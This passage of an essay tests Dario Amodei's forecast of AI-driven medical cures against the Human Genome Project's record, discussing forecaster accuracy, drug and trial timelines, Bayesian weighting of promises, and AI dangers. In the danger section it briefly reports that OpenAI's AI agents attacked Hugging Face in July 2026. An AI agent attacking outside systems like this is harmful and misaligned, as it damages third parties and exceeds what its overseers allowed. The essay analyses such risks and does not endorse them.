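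Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts of test scores with forecasts of wider effects. It scores 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and its social media posts, on their predictions for the end of 2025. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
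| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security problems) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the test results fairly well. They were less accurate about effects, overestimating some and underestimating others. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, but even this group predicted only about half the actual revenue.

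Revenue is closer to an impact than a test score is, because it shows that customers think the product is worth paying for, but it doesn't show that anyone is healthier. Drug companies also paid Celera for its data years before patients gained anything from it.

Todd (2026) reached a similar verdict on the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have yet to confirm the result. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18. He also reports that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment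 or economic output by now, and there has been none. His conclusion supports his own 2025 argument that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he also lists his mistakes.

Todd's estimate comes from forecasts about the next few months, most of them about what AI could do, so it would be a mistake to apply the same factor to Amodei's decade and expect his cures in ten to 30 years.

Amodei's timetable in *Machines of Loving Grace* starts only when "powerful AI" exists, and that capability is still in dispute. If AI that outperforms leading professionals in every desk job comes this century, the institute's median expert expects it around 2050. The panel's recent errors are a reason to expect it sooner, but scores on short tests may be a poor guide to that date. The genome record doesn't help to settle it, and is a weak basis for doubting AI's abilities, because the project's technical work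 is the part that went well.

### From a faster laboratory to a patient

The comparison has more force against predictions of cures. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach patients. Finding a target and a compound and testing the compound in animals takes five years, and human trials and the regulator's review take seven. If AI cuts the first five years to one and leaves the rest unchanged, the drug still takes eight years, which shortens the wait by only a third. Even if the laboratory work took no time, the trials and review would still take seven years.

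These are round numbers, but people on both sides use similar ones. According to NDTV, drugmakers say that developing a drug takes 10 to 12 years in all, most of it spent on testing. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline.

That leaves little time for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness to become "relics of the past" by late 2036, as he predicts. On the eight-year path, a company would have to start work by late 2028 and succeed at the first attempt, and doctors would then have to treat nearly all patients immediately. Drugs already in trials could arrive sooner, but their developers did not have the powerful AI on which his forecast depends.

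AI could improve the odds by running many projects at the same time. If each drug that enters trials has a 12 percent chance of approval, 20 independent candidates for the same disease have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one approved drug. In practice the candidates would not be independent, because drugs for one disease often share a target and fail together if the target is wrong. Running more projects also doesn't make success come any sooner.

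The genome's delays were longer than eight years, and AI might have avoided some of them. Trajanoska and colleagues found a median of 25 years from a genetic discovery to an approved drug, with roughly 16 of those years before human trials. If AI had cut the 16 years to one, the total would have been about ten. Critics therefore can't simply apply the genome's delay to AI, which may speed up the stage that took longest. But ten years would still use up all of Amodei's decade.

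#### Could the trials be shorter?

Amodei expects trials to shrink as well, because detecting a larger effect takes fewer patients. Suppose that 10 percent of untreated patients have a heart attack during a trial. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that lowers the figure to 9 percent. They need about 430 in each group if the drug lowers it to 5 percent.

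He also wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of some tests. A program might predict whether a drug is toxic, so that companies could test it on fewer animal species, or it might help them choose the dose. Researchers might compare treated patients with the records of earlier patients instead of recruiting a full control group. They might also rely more on surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, as LDL cholesterol does for heart attacks.

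In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo responds to an interview in which Amodei guessed that trials of better drugs would take about a year. Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and campaigns for faster trials, argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but researchers still have to recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them.

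Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in older women. Drug tests on rats with their ovaries removed predict the effect in women unusually well. About 84 percent of phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with an average of 58 percent across all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Even women at high risk seldom break a bone in any given year, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

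This is good evidence because osteoporosis researchers already have the kind of reliable way to predict which drugs will work that AI is supposed to provide. But existing osteoporosis drugs prevent only some fractures. If a new one prevented nearly all of them, the difference would be clear after far fewer fractures, and a company with a large trial could stop early. Teslo acknowledges this in a footnote but says early stopping is no general solution. Early stopping helps least with diseases that take decades to develop, since very few people in either group fall ill in the first years. It also leaves less time to notice side effects that develop slowly.

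Amodei and Teslo agree that better surrogate endpoints would save time. For the PCSK9 antibodies, relying on LDL saved about two years. But researchers first need data from long trials to prove that a surrogate predicts the real outcome. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials. Companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would benefit every competitor, and the regulator's process was slow. These were bigger obstacles than the science. AI could help analyze the data but could not make the companies share it.

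The length of trials also affects which diseases attract investment. The FDA accepts quick surrogate endpoints in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and a 2015 study cited by Teslo found that blood cancers drew 112 percent more private investment. If AI improves drug design and nothing else changes, patients with leukaemia may benefit long before patients with Alzheimer's disease.

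Relaxing the rules has risks too. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that regulators should still require a randomised trial when nothing else can settle the question. It also argues that they should check AI models against real patients' outcomes, since agreement with another model proves little.

The outcome depends heavily on how far trials can shrink:

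| Assumption | Years before human trials | Years of trials and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| AI speeds up only the laboratory work | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Trials also go as fast as elexacaftor's | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Trials also take only the year that Amodei guessed | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A four-year path is possible for some diseases, although elexacaftor, the newest ingredient of Trikafta, was exceptionally fast. The COVID vaccines are the best precedent for the two-year path. Their trials produced results within months because so many people were catching the virus, and few diseases have so many new cases.

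### One dataset and a general problem-solver

Supporters of AI can object that the genome project produced a dataset, while the AI they expect would do research. Amodei, borrowing from economics, argues that extra intelligence helps only where intelligence is what's lacking, just as an air force short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. In biology, Amodei expects slow experiments and missing data to hold AI up at first, and AI to gradually find ways around them, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals.

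Some readers think Amodei expects too little of AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. The commenter sees no reason for progress to stop there. Amodei addresses this in a footnote to his essay. He thinks powerful AI will probably help build even more powerful AI, but that each further gain in intelligence will achieve less.

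The genome sequence was a dataset, so researchers still had to devise the experiments, and geneticists had to wait for CRISPR to come out of unrelated work on bacteria. An AI system that could act as a researcher and follow every field of biology at once might find more tools like CRISPR, and sooner.

AI would still need measurements. Transformer contrasts biology with weather forecasting, where scientists can describe the atmosphere with equations. Biologists have no such equations for the body and can't even list everything it contains, so an AI model has to learn from observations. Existing records are often little help, because researchers collected them for other purposes and left out things that later turned out to matter. Derek Lowe says the drug industry has piles of data that nobody knows how to clean up.

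New data can take years to collect. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, points out that researchers can't speed up the measurement of a monkey's lifespan. He also says that much laboratory work is still hard for robots because it requires delicate handling and constant small decisions. AI might identify surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that make trials shorter, but it would have to learn them from trials that run at today's pace.

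Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist, makes a similar case in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*. She argues that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures for cancer more than a shortage of intelligence does. She still expects AI to help design drugs, run trials and reduce paperwork.

A lack of measurements limited genomics and will limit AI, more in some diseases than in others. AI should do best where experiments are quick and cheap, such as those on proteins and cells in a dish. It will help least with ageing and Alzheimer's disease, where the results that matter take years to appear. Amodei could therefore be right about the pace of laboratory discovery but wrong about those diseases.

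Forecasters also face the risk that facts about nature will limit progress. With better reasoning, Collins might have predicted that most of the variants behind common diseases have weak effects, but he could not have changed that. Nobody yet knows which facts of this kind will slow AI.

### What a promise is worth

The genome project is only one case, and people remember it partly because its promises were grand. How much one failure should count depends on what a person already knows. Someone with no idea how often such promises come true might treat every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and so start with an estimate of 50 percent. One failure would lower that to 33 percent. Someone who had counted 100 similar promises, five of which came true, would lower their estimate only from 5 percent to 4.95 percent.

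Deciding which promises are similar is harder. Reid's list of cure-all promises gives a very low success rate, while a list of recent forecasts about AI's abilities would give a much higher one. Forecasters also err in different directions in different fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a forecasting tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, while the institute's panels have underestimated AI. No list exactly fits a forecast that AI will transform medicine, so a careful forecaster would try several and see how much the success rates differ.

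Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a promise should add. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Imagine 10,000 bold medical forecasts, of which 5 percent will come true. Suppose that qualified insiders promise success in 90 percent of the cases that will come true. They also do so in 60 percent of those that won't, because they are hopeful people who need funding. The chance that a promised result arrives is then:

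(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 0.07

Next, suppose independent evidence appears that is ten times more likely if the forecast is true than if it is false. In the table, this evidence appears in 50 percent of the true cases and 5 percent of the false ones.

| | Will come true | Won't come true | Chance of coming true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Insiders promise success | 450 | 5,700 | 7% |
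| The independent evidence also appears | 225 | 285 | 44% |

The promise raises the chance by only two percentage points, and the independent evidence then raises it to 44 percent. A critic might conclude from the genome record that insiders promise success just as often when they are wrong as when they are right, which changes the 60 percent to 90. The promise would then be worthless as evidence for or against the forecast, so the chance would stay at 5 percent. The same independent evidence would still raise it to 34 percent.

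The starting point matters more. Someone who starts at 1 percent instead of 5 would reach only 13 percent after considering both the promise and the evidence. Much of the disagreement about AI and medicine probably comes from people seeing the same results but starting with different expectations.

Evidence this strong is rare. AlphaFold's success doesn't qualify, because DeepMind could well have built it even if AI were never going to cure most diseases. A series of AI-designed drugs that worked in phase II trials against new targets would be much better evidence.

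The early trial results point slightly the other way. Up to the end of 2023, four of ten drugs from AI-native companies succeeded in phase II. Exactly four successes would occur about 24 percent of the time if the drugs' true success rate was the usual 35 percent or so, but only about 4 percent of the time if AI had doubled the rate to 70 percent. The result is therefore about six times as likely if AI brought no improvement as if it doubled the rate. But companies designed those drugs with much weaker AI, so the result is weak evidence about the systems Amodei expects.

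### Forecasts of danger

The argument from delay applies to cures because developers have to prove that a treatment is safe and that it works, while a person who wants to do harm doesn't have to prove either.

AI capabilities can lead to harm quickly, because AI can affect the outside world without the years of testing that a new drug has to pass. In July 2026, for example, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An attack on one company is far from a catastrophe, and it doesn't show that AI could cause one.

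Physical harm is more difficult. A person making a biological weapon would need materials and laboratory skills, and living things are as unpredictable for an attacker as for a drug company. But an attacker can accept failures and side effects that no regulator would allow. Forecasters have also underestimated AI's abilities in this area. Participants in the survey scored by Epoch AI gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high by the end of 2025, and it did. The rating is OpenAI's own assessment of what its models could help someone do and doesn't measure actual attacks.

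Amodei makes much the same distinction between benefits and dangers. He worries that regulators will use existing rules to slow AI's use in medicine, while few rules will guard against its dangers. He proposes that outside experts test the most capable models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research, and that governments be able to block models that fail.

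Sceptics reply that warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI, as promises of cures do. An opinion article in Salon argues that the promise of utopia and the threat of doom are the same sales pitch, since both make AI seem boundlessly powerful and encourage the public to leave it to a few companies. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha believes Amodei is earnest but accepts that Anthropic benefits from this picture of AI.

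This is a good reason to give a company head's warning little weight by itself, as with a promise in the Bayes example, but not to think the danger is unreal. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence than any warning, and it embarrassed OpenAI. Some people also doubt the cures without dismissing the dangers. Javorsky rejects the claim that superintelligence will cure cancer, yet she works at the Future of Life Institute, which is well known for warning about advanced AI.

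#### What became of the fears about the genome

The genome project prompted fears as well as hopes, and their outcomes were mixed. The most common fear was genetic discrimination, which Clinton and Venter both raised in June 2000. In his essay for Scientific American, Ogbunu recalls *Gattaca*, a 1997 film about a society that ranks people by their genes.

A few real cases did occur, but nothing like the society in *Gattaca* has appeared. In 2001 a US government agency sued the railway company Burlington Northern Santa Fe for secretly testing the DNA of workers who had reported wrist injuries, and the company settled for $2.2 million the following year. In 2008 Congress banned health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, although the law does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

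The law probably deserves some of the credit, so the outcome doesn't show that the warnings were foolish. Weak prediction also helped, because a polygenic score that misses most future patients is a poor guide both for doctors and for employers who want to avoid hiring people who will fall ill. In this case the fear and the hope both assumed that genes would predict illness well, and both were exaggerated.

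Other harms did not depend on that assumption. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. His announcement came six years after scientists had described CRISPR as a gene-editing tool and five years before any regulator approved a treatment made with it. In 2023 hackers obtained personal information, including ancestry details, about nearly seven million 23andMe customers without needing to know what any of the variants did.

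The genome record is therefore a better reason to discount a warning about AI when the feared harm depends on the same slow steps as a cure. Someone trying to design an entirely new disease would run into many of the gaps in knowledge that delay new drugs, but someone using AI to break into a hospital's computers would not.
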